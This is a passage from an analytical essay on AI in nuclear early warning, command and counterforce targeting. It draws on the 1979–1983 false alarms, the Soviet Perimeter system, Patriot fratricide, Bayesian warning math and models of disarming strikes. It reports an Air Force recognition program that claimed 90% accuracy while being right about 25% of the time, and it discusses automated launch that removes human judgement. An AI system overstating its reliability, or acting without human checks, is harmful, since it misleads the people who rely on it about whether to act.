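The results for pairs of countries are more relevant here. Joint spending has no significant effect on direct conflict between the two states. When indirect conflict is also counted, meaning that one country supports the other's enemies, an 11% rise in joint spending is associated with a 5.3% lower risk of conflict ten years later, with no sign of escalation in the short run. This estimate rests on only 61 conflicts, and the 5.3% is a relative reduction in a risk that is already tiny for any given pair.

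Benmelech and Monteiro argue that their estimates, if anything, make military spending look more dangerous than it is, because countries arm when they expect a war. That is plausible, but economic growth could bias the estimates the other way. A growing country can afford a bigger army and is also less likely to have a civil war, whatever the army does.

Their result on indirect conflict does expose a gap in the older studies. Nuclear powers often fight through other states, and counting only direct disputes misses most of this fighting. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling* makes indirect conflict part of the paradox, arguing from conflicts in 2025 that deterrence between the nuclear patrons of non-nuclear states leaves those states room to fight. These conflicts can illustrate the mechanism, but showing how often it operates would require a comparison with rivalries in which the client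 states stayed at peace.

### What a study of AI would need

An equivalent study of AI would start with a list of the dates when each nuclear state began using AI for each purpose, just as Kroenig and Trager list the year each state's weapons could first reach each rival. No such public list exists. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there is "only nascent evidence, at best" about how militaries will seek to use AI in their nuclear systems. The dated events on record are mostly pledges about human control, such as the American one of 2022 and the Lima statement of 2024, and using their dates as dates of adoption would be misleading.

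Existing measures of nuclear stability wouldn't help predict AI's effect on deterrence either. They depend on which weapons can reach which country and how many warheads each side has. AI in early warning or command changes neither, so these datasets would show no change when a state adopted it. AI that tracked mobile missiles could eliminate a state's second-strike capability, and the datasets would still list that state and its rival as a stable pair.

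Even if someone assembled the dates of AI adoption, a study would need about 300 observations before adoption and 300 after, each covering one pair of states for one year, to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the yearly chance of a dispute from 7% to 14%. Today's nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, so collecting the data after adoption would take a little over eight years if every pair adopted AI at once and each year were independent of the last. Neither assumption is realistic. Most disputes come from a handful of pairs, so it would take much longer, and the software would have changed many times by then.

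States would choose whether to adopt AI, so selection would again be a problem. Horowitz expects the states most tempted by automation to be those that doubt their second strike. If he is right and those states also have more disputes, AI would appear to cause disputes even if it had no effect. A single before-and-after comparison would average the periods of too much and too little trust in AI that he predicts.

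The paradox makes the result hard to interpret even with perfect data. If disputes increased after two rivals adopted AI, AI may have made them more reckless. Or better warning may have made both feel safe from a surprise attack, and so freer to quarrel over smaller things, in which case the risk of nuclear war would have fallen.

Researchers would learn more from outcomes that technology affects more directly, such as the number of false alarms a warning system produces or the time officers take to dismiss one. False alarms are much more common than disputes, and a military could compare either measure before and after a software change without waiting for a crisis. But the records belong to the militaries, which makes them hard for researchers to obtain.

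## The record of automation in nuclear warning and control

Some records of false alarms are now public, mostly American ones from 1979 and 1980. They provide another precedent for AI, and for some uses a better one than missiles. The ICBM shortened the time an attack takes to arrive, while automated warning changed how leaders learn that an attack is coming, as AI in early warning would.

Hesse and Bartha thought a good analogy usually needs a causal connection, and that connection is nearly the same in past warning systems and in ones that would use AI. A machine turns sensor readings into a claim about an attack, an officer with a few minutes decides how far to believe it, and leaders act on what the officer passes on. A learned program would do the machine's part and leave the rest unchanged. The comparison is much weaker for software that searches for submarines, and it only partly fits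 a language model that drafts options.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, say that rule-based automation often improves reliability in predictable settings, as with airline autopilots, but often performs poorly in new ones. Nuclear warning involves both, since harmless events are routine and a real attack would be new.

### From sensor to president

In the 1950s the United States and Canada built more than 400 radar stations to detect bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. By the early 1960s new radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of missiles. In October 1960 one in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of an attack, which officers quickly recognised as false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

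Satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust later increased the warning time to 25–30 minutes. In 1972 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, began networking the sensors through computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. By 1981 the latest version of the system had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions, and was five years late, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

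*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, described how the system worked. A satellite detected a heat source, and software compared it with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars should have detected the missile itself some minutes later. The two kinds of sensor relied on different physics, so each could check the other. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to SAC's headquarters, the Pentagon and a backup site in Maryland. All three also received readings directly from the satellites and some of the radars.

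If anything looked suspicious, officers at the four command posts held a missile display conference. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 147 about possible threats to North America and 3,703 routine ones. Four of these conferences led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people. The causes were a falling rocket body, test data, a Soviet training launch on an unusual path and a bad chip. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

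Horowitz's worry that engineers would have to train AI on simulated attacks applies only to recognizing a mass attack, of which there are no recordings. Satellites have recorded many real test launches, so a machine-learning program could train on genuine examples of a single missile leaving its silo.

### Launch on warning

Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack and before the enemy's warheads land. This saves missiles in silos from destruction, but the leader has to decide from sensor data alone.

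Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive (all figures here are invented). Detection and the first conference take 5 minutes, confirmation by radar takes 10 more, and sending the order and launching takes 8. That leaves the president 7 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might leave none. If software confirmed the attack in one minute instead of ten, the president would have 16 minutes. This added time is the best argument for using AI in early warning.

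At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, that a radar had detected a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. The alarm was false, but it left him to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

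Since the late 1950s, the Air Force had wanted missiles that could launch within minutes, and the Minuteman was such a missile, as the National Security Archive notes in its work on launch on warning. According to the Archive's 2012 account, the former missile officer Bruce Blair argues that safeguards, including confirmation that an attack was really happening, weakened once planners built a "launch under attack" option into American war plans in the late 1970s.

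Bombers pose a milder version of the problem, because they can take off and come back. In *False Missile Alerts*, Defence Secretary Brown (1980) explained to President Jimmy Carter that SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to raise the alert of those on the ground at any sign of missiles, however unlikely. Ending the flights removed the risk of crashes like the one at Thule, but it made the bombers depend more on the warning system.

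### Test data on the live system, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was turned down for lack of money.

Within about a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting no attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memoranda for Carter, puts the final judgement that the alarm was false at less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts it at eight minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown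 wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

A machine-learning system in place of NORAD's computers might well have made the same mistake, and with more confidence. If engineers had trained it on simulated attacks, it would have learned to recognise exactly the kind of data that a realistic test scenario contains.

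Officers discovered the error because they could see the sensors' raw readings by a separate route. AI would remove that check if it merged all the data into one assessment and the military stopped showing officers the raw readings, but not if it only added another assessment. Conventional software could also do the checking, since comparing an attack warning with sensors that have detected nothing doesn't require machine learning.

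### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, used declassified documents to reconstruct the night's events on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). At about 2:25 a.m. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later, 200. Two minutes after the first reading, bomber crews had orders to board and start their engines. The screens cleared and the crews shut the engines down, but then SAC's screens showed 2,020 ICBMs. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screens showed 200 submarine missiles, followed by 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

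The Pentagon duty officer called a conference and ten minutes later raised it to a threat assessment conference, which triggered preparations to get command aircraft into the air. One in the Pacific took off although NORAD had already judged the data false. The alert lasted 33 minutes, but the aircraft stayed up for several hours.

NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false numbers, and NORAD couldn't see what it was sending to everyone else. Three days later it ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and the false warning recurred. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that a program installed to catch a repeat failed. SAC started its aircraft engines again and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference.

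Hart and Goldwater report that three clues exposed the error: the sensors were silent, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different things. They concluded that "the total system worked properly" and that the country had not come close to nuclear war. In 1985 testimony, however, GAO said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators seem right about the missiles, since nobody took any step towards launching them. Podvig criticizes the officers, who could see that the sensors were silent yet gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. He finds no good reason why they didn't end the alert much sooner. Their checklists had no option for distrusting the system.

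Better analysis by AI would not have helped, because the chip corrupted the results after the analysis was finished. AI could also have weakened all three clues. If officers had seen only a combined assessment, they would not have known that the sensors had detected nothing. A language model's fluent summary of the numbers might have hidden how absurd they were, though a good model might equally have pointed this out. If every command post had used the same AI, they would probably have agreed even when it was wrong. GAO later criticised the command posts for processing and displaying data differently, because the differences could cause confusion in an attack, but in 1980 their disagreement was useful evidence.

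NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer contained a space for the number of missiles. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the officers who judge whether an attack is under way stay separate from those who respond to it. An AI system that both assessed the attack and drafted the response would undo that separation, even if a person approved each step.

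Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real warning, and he told Carter he was determined to prevent that.

### Five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported the launch of an American Minuteman missile, then four more (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The usual explanation is that the satellite registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

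Petrov judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that he expected the United States to start a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also doubted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) quotes an interview in which he described his judgment less analytically, as "a funny feeling in my gut".

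A learned detector could probably have avoided this error if its training data had included enough reflections at odd angles. It could not have reproduced Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm, which was about how wars start rather than the image. Designers could add a rule that attacks come in large numbers, but an enemy who learned of it could start with a few missiles. AI might also have removed his second reason, distrust of the satellites, because an officer whose system had been right for years would have had less cause to doubt it.

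Analysts disagree about how close this false alarm came to causing a war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz says that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig disagrees in a 2022 post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He says that Petrov made a good call under stress and told his superiors he thought the alarm was false. But he argues that Petrov saved the world only if the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning posture, and he doubts that it did. If he is right, the Soviet policy of not launching on warning alone was a second safeguard, which would have worked even if every officer in the bunker had believed the alarm.

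### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system, which the West often calls the "dead hand", was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders. Accounts differ, but the usual steps are these:

1. In a crisis, the leaders switch the system on. (Not every account includes this step.)
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they find any, the system tries to contact the General Staff, the military's central command.
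4. If nobody answers, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew fires command rockets, which transmit launch orders to the rest of the nuclear force.

The main dispute is about the fourth step. In the National Security Archive account, which draws on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, a few people in the bunker still launch the rockets, so the system is semi-automatic. But the Archive says the system may have minimised the human safeguards that American officials relied on, and Blair was uneasy that launch orders depended on so few people and so much automation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes disagreement about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It describes the rockets as alerting commanders, who carry out the launch. American launch orders also travelled automatically,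 but only after a person had activated them.

Perimeter may have made launch on warning less tempting. Leaders who are sure that their forces will retaliate even if they die can wait to see whether a warning is real. Perimeter also waited for explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a missile launch. An AI version that fired on a prediction of attack would lose both advantages. Even so, all of Perimeter's conditions could have been met without an attack, for example if an accidental explosion had coincided with a communications failure.

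### Patriot

In every well-known nuclear false alarm, people overruled the machine. Analysts often cite Patriot, an American air-defence system, as a case in which people did not. Its computer classifies incoming objects and can fire on them with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-seeking missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. Less than two weeks later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

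The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attack its designers had in mind, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The battery that hit the Tornado also lacked full communications links, so its crew didn't have the kind of independent evidence that American officers had in 1979.

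Laboratory experiments on automation bias are better evidence of how often people trust machines too much, because two accidents can't show that. The Patriot crews also expected real missiles every day, unlike a warning officer in peacetime. Their closest nuclear equivalent is an officer on duty during a war, with missiles already flying nearby.

### What a warning is worth

In Iraq, friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft. The same arithmetic applies to nuclear warning. Let p be the chance of an attack in a given period, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm when there is no attack. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a warning is real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

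Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming on any given day, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. The chance that a warning is real is then about 1%, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

If AI cut false alarms to 1 day in 100,000, warnings would come about once every 138 years instead of once every 2.7 years, and the chance that a warning is real would rise to about 50%.

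The table also includes a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000 a day, and a case in which the officers wait for a radar to confirm the warning. The radar works independently of the satellites, also detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000.

| Chance that a satellite warning is real | False alarm 1 day in 1,000 | False alarm 1 day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
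| Quiet day, satellite only | 1% | 50% |
| Quiet day, radar then shows nothing | 0.01% | 1% |
| Crisis, satellite only | 50% | 99% |
| Crisis, radar then shows nothing | 1% | 50% |

Reducing false alarms helps because bomber crews start their engines less often and a rival's officers have fewer sudden alerts to misread. In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers reacting to an American alert could start a "chain reaction", and a defence official could not rule it out.

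But leaders have more reason to believe each warning from the better system. In the earlier example of rivals A and B, a chance of attack just over 20% was enough to justify striking first at a vulnerable enemy. On a quiet day, leaders with that threshold would ignore the old system's warning but act on the new one's, and about half the time they would be wrong. With these numbers, improving the system makes possible a mistaken launch that leaders' distrust of the old system would have prevented. Waiting for the radar would fix this on a quiet day by bringing the chance of an attack back down to 1%. In a crisis, waiting would bring the chance down only to 50%, and a policy of launch on warning may leave no time to wait.

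All this assumes that leaders know the false alarm rate. If they believe it is 1 in 100,000 because the system passed its simulated tests, but unusual sunlight raises it to 1 in 1,000, they will think a warning is 50% likely to be real when the true figure is 1%. They would also have few chances to discover the error. Officers in 1980 had handled dozens of possible threats a year and knew that none had been an attack, but an officer whose system gives a warning once in 138 years has no such experience.

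Independence between the sensors matters just as much. With the older false alarm rate, a warning from both satellite and radar has a 91% chance of being real. If the same AI interprets both, and 1 in 10 of the satellite's false alarms also causes a false radar warning, that chance falls to 9%, though the officers may still believe it is 91%.

### What the records leave out

Every error described here was caught and later declassified or at least discussed, so the record can't show how often errors went unnoticed. The Soviet record is much thinner than the American one, but even NORAD kept no records of equipment faults before June 1980 and could say only that they might happen two or three times a year. The public first learned in 2012 of a precursor on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. GAO reported in 1985 that NORAD was still having false events, and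 Blair wrote in the early 1990s that failures had continued, although they triggered no alerts.

Investigators could at least examine the machines. After the false alarms of June 1980, they checked more than 400 circuits and 3,000 wires, and several laboratories examined the suspect chip and ruled out tarnish, but the chip never failed again in later tests. NORAD also could not reproduce exactly how test data had reached the live display in 1979.

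The faults of rule-based systems were therefore harder to trace than people sometimes assume. But NORAD's engineers understood what each part was for, so they could remove the danger by taking the missile count out of the test message, even without knowing exactly why the chip had failed. A learned detector that mistakes a cloud for a missile may have no single part to replace, and engineers who retrain it on that cloud can't be sure what else they have changed.

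## Models of a disarming strike

Finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles is the use of AI that most resembles the earlier technology shocks. Better sonar and more accurate missiles also made weapons easier to destroy, and analysts judged their effect by estimating how many weapons would survive a first strike. The same measure works for this use of AI, because an algorithm that picks out a missile launcher in a satellite image makes the launcher easier to find, as a better camera would.

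### Counting the survivors

Analysts usually break the destruction of each weapon into steps. The attacker has to find the weapon, track it until a warhead arrives, and hit it with a warhead that works. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the chance of destroying that weapon. Analysts repeat this for the whole arsenal, add up the weapons expected to survive, and subtract those the attacker's missile defences would stop.

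Silos don't move, so an attacker only has to destroy them. Press estimates in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that two American warheads had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96% chance today. On average, 21 out of 100 silos would have survived such an attack in 1985, and 4 would survive today. This gain came from better guidance and owes little to AI.

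With mobile weapons, the first two steps are the hard ones. After its last sighting, a launcher could be anywhere within a circle that grows as the launcher drives (the real shape depends on the roads). If twice as much time passes between the sighting and the strike, the circle has four times the area, and the attacker needs about four times as many warheads to cover it. Software that reads satellite images in a minute instead of an hour would shrink the circle without any new weapon.

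### One hundred launchers

Suppose an attacker has the same chance p of destroying each of a state's 100 mobile launchers, and the outcomes are independent. On average, 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives | The same with 200 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
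| 99% | 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |

If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of an enemy's 100 launchers, the enemy would almost certainly still be able to retaliate. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% against each launcher.

Theorists and policymakers have long disagreed about whether the second or third column matters more. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described the dispute in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Most academic theorists think that a first strike is pointless if even a few weapons survive. For them, raising the success rate from 80% to 95% changes nothing, because some launchers will almost certainly survive either way. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats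 losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. By that standard the same improvement is a large gain, since the average number of surviving launchers falls from 20 to 5. Modelling can't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on what losses a leader would accept.

### When the errors are shared

Independence is a fair assumption for mechanical faults in the attacker's missiles, but a poor one for detection failures when a single program looks for all 100 launchers. If the defender changes something the program relies on, the program may miss most of the launchers at once.

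*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a US Air Force program trained to recognise a single missile seen at a slant. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate. If those were the rates for destroying launchers, a planner who relied on the reported rate would expect 10 out of 100 launchers to survive, when about 75 would.

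In a hypothetical attack on 100 launchers, a tracking system has a 90% chance of working as designed. If it works, the attacker destroys each launcher with 99.9% probability. If the enemy's disguises fool it, that probability falls to 51%. The overall success rate is 95%, so five launchers survive on average, as they would if each strike independently had a 95% chance of success. But the chance that none survives is 81%, compared with 0.6% for independent strikes. The chance that about half survive is 10%, whereas with independent strikes the chance of even 20 survivors is less than one in a million.

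Shared errors can make a first strike more tempting. In the earlier example of rivals A and B, A loses 100 units if B attacks first. Suppose that if A strikes first, it loses nothing if no launcher survives, 30 units if a handful do and 95 if half do. With independent outcomes, A loses about 30 units on average by striking, so a strike makes sense only if A is more than 30% sure that B will attack. With shared errors, the average loss falls to about 12 units and the threshold to about 12%. But A can't measure the chance that the disguises work, and if it is 30% instead of 10%, the threshold is back at about 30%.

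To be 95% confident that the chance of such a failure is below 1%, A would need about 300 realistic trials without one. It can't run any, because a realistic trial would mean starting a war. B may also keep some of its countermeasures out of its peacetime exercises, as Fetter and Sankaran point out, so A's software could train for years on launchers that behave differently from the ones it would face. They note that Patriot's software failed in the 1991 Gulf War because the incoming missiles broke up in flight. Fixing it took eleven software changes, and A would have no time to make such changes during a disarming strike.

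The defender's forces can also share a weakness, because they all need to receive orders. In theory, a cyberattack on the command system could disable silos, submarines and bombers together. Winter-Levy thinks AI could matter most here, though he is very uncertain. But the attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and some forces can act without the network. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

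### The case for growing vulnerability

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that the nuclear stalemate is eroding, and Press's later paper explains what AI adds to their argument. Drones, ground sensors and radar satellites now collect far more data than human analysts can read, and AI can pick out faint patterns in it. Press concedes that early algorithms were easy to fool, but expects them to improve with more data.

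His best evidence is from the Cold War. He says the United States was at times following every Soviet missile submarine, and that the Soviets often didn't know how exposed they were. He calls submarines "fail-deadly" because the safest part of an arsenal could become the most vulnerable without its owner noticing. He also criticises analysts who conclude that submarines are safe after showing that one sensor can't find them. The Americans combined many sensors, placed them where submarines had to pass, and practised for decades on real patrols.

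This criticism is fair, but it applies more to some countries than to others. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, while American submarines sail straight into it. The Soviet case is therefore a better guide to China's submarines today than to America's.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues instead that a disarming strike has been out of reach because the satellites, drones and interceptors it needs cost too much. By the mid-2030s, Pimpale expects AI to do most of the design and paperwork and to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. This would change the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends. For example, if a missile costs $1 million, a defender who stops it with a $10 million interceptor spends ten times as much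 as the attacker, while one who uses a $100,000 interceptor spends a tenth as much.

The argument is weakest on how much AI would cut costs. Research and overheads make up between about half and 70% of spending at two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs by roughly 70 to 80%. Pimpale argues that much of the production cost is office work too, and that some components cost far more than their materials. That may be right, but a threefold saving would leave the interceptor at over $3 million, a tenfold saving would only bring it to the same cost as the missile, and a $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold saving.

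Missile defence could make up for an imperfect strike, but according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If five single-warhead missiles survive the strike and four interceptors are fired at each, the chance of stopping all five is about 81%. If each missile also releases four convincing decoys, there are 25 objects to hit and fewer than two interceptors for each, so on average more than one warhead gets through. Winter-Levy notes that decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but a rival has a strong incentive to hide the data needed for that.

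### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so a navy hunting submarines has to rely mainly on sound. The ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says that, at best, AI software might combine sonar, magnetic readings and satellite data to find signals that people would miss. He thinks this would be extremely hard, and that a state could confuse the software just by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers.

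Specialists who have studied the newer methods mostly agree with him. Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found a real improvement only in AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, and that improvement is gradual. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second strike for at least 20 years. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent "for now".

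The sharpest disagreement is about wakes. Pimpale says that radar satellites can detect the trace a moving submarine leaves on the surface in certain conditions, and that a large constellation could search the oceans this way. Fetter and Sankaran say that only a shallow, fast submarine makes waves big enough to see, and that a satellite could see them only if its operators already knew where to look. A slow submarine 100 metres down leaves no detectable wave. Submarines can avoid this kind of detection by staying slow and deep, so Fetter and Sankaran's objection seems decisive against this method.

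### Launchers on land

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines, and the debate about them is more evenly balanced. Satellite cameras need daylight and clear skies, so they are not the main threat. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four would have been visible at once less than 1% of the time. Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, and they have become much cheaper. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that adding one to a planned military system would cost about $1 billion, and a Finnish company now builds small ones for $5–10 million. But each small satellite covers about a hundredth of the area covered by one of the planned satellites, so matching one would still cost $0.5–1 billion. The cost of watching a country has therefore fallen much less than the cost of a single satellite.

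*Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021), a doctoral thesis, simulated radar satellites trying to follow mobile launchers, then modelled attacks based on what the satellites saw. Tracking the launchers took at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap countermeasures could defeat the satellites. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a planned American radar system could follow Chinese launchers continuously, but thought the American arsenal was so large that their survival still was not guaranteed.

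Hiding launchers can be very simple. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and dummy vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary lorry, among hundreds of thousands of real ones. Such disguises make false alarms a serious problem for the attacker. Fetter and Sankaran say that if there were a million other vehicles for each launcher, a program that mistook only 0.01% of them for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. An attacker who had to strike all 101 would soon run out of warheads.

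Hiding has also worked in practice. Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002), in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, found that hiding among civilian traffic, buildings and woods had protected long-range mobile missiles in the Persian Gulf and Kosovo. Modern image recognition, which came later, is probably much better at spotting a vehicle under trees. But Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI could also help the hider, improving deception so much that it becomes a "fog of war machine", as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports. Press replies that even people who doubt AI's power to find weapons admit that it will make the weapons' owners less confident.

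Horowitz's objection that launchers move before a warhead arrives is strongest when a state has already sent them out. In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their launchers in garrisons at known locations. Fetter and Sankaran worry that better surveillance could show an attacker that launchers were about to leave, giving it a reason to strike at once. A state that fears this might send its launchers out earlier in a crisis, which its rival could mistake for preparation to attack.

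### Hiding, moving and multiplying

In the case histories, states that feared their nuclear forces were vulnerable hid their weapons, moved them or built more. The Soviet Union did this more slowly than the United States. Winter-Levy says the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, but never good enough for a disarming strike.

Building more weapons still helps an arsenal survive a disarming strike, as the last column of the launcher table shows, but it can start an arms race, the main concern in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). Other protective measures raise the risk of accidents. Launchers that drive faster crash more often, and a state that fears losing its communications may let junior officers decide to launch.

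Press prefers a mixed force, with some weapons in silos and others on the move. Suppose, using the figures from the made-up case, that an attacker has an 81% chance of destroying every weapon of one kind. If the enemy has three kinds, and a trick that hides one kind doesn't help hide the others, the chance of destroying everything falls to 53%. This protection disappears if the attacker uses one AI system for all three and a single breakthrough exposes them together, but a single trick could then also fool the system about all three.

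### Could AI outrun the countermeasures?

Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI improves an attacker's chances faster than the defender can adapt. If it does, there could be a dangerous period before the defender catches up. Military hardware is slow to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. The paper warns that if AI speeds up science, it may be impossible to stay ahead of an adversary on that timescale.

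Attackers also need hardware, which can be delayed. The US Navy's large Orca underwater drone is about five years late (O'Connor 2026, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*). AI can speed up design more than construction and testing. If half of an eleven-year programme is design work and AI makes that half ten times faster, the programme still takes about six years. Pimpale accepts that experiments will limit the pace, but estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could be ready for a disarming strike in two to five years. That is less time than it takes to develop a new class of submarine, but much more than it takes to put up nets, build dummy launchers or keep more of the existing submarines at sea. Pimpale thinks the leading country could also counter these measures faster than the defender could invent new ones. It would have to keep its lead through several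 rounds of measures and countermeasures, and be sure it had won the last one.

The most worrying case is an attacker that improves only its software. A new program that reads data the attacker already collects could be ready in months, with no visible construction. If the defender could protect itself only by building new submarines or tunnels, it might stay vulnerable for years. Lalwani doubts that a president would act on a machine's assessment of where all of China's weapons are, and Winter-Levy notes that the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to attack the Soviet Union. Soviet missiles also sat in vulnerable launch sites for years without being attacked. These are only a few cases, and American leaders at the time had no system predicting that a strike would succeed.

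A rival wouldn't see the new software, so it would have to guess how good it was. It might guess too low and leave its forces exposed. It could also spend heavily and put its missiles on higher alert against a capability that didn't exist, as the United States did during the missile gap.

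## Experiments, wargames and surveys involving AI

To study how leaders would react to a rival's software that they can't inspect, researchers describe an imaginary crisis to people, change one detail about AI and compare the answers. Other researchers have language models play the national leaders. These studies don't require AI to resemble the ICBM, but they do require the imaginary crisis to resemble a real one in whatever drives people's choices. That is hard to check because real nuclear crises are so rare.

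### An automated threat over Estonia

A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Schelling compared this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window should win, provided the other driver sees it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) discuss their experiments on whether automated launch could make nuclear threats believable in the same way.

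Their scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Respondents first read a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear use, then one in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored his warning. In one form of this nuclear threat, Putin kept the launch decision. In the other, a computer would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

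After each version, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat (its credibility) and said whether Britain should cross the line anyway (its effectiveness). Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions beforehand, so they couldn't change them to fit the results.

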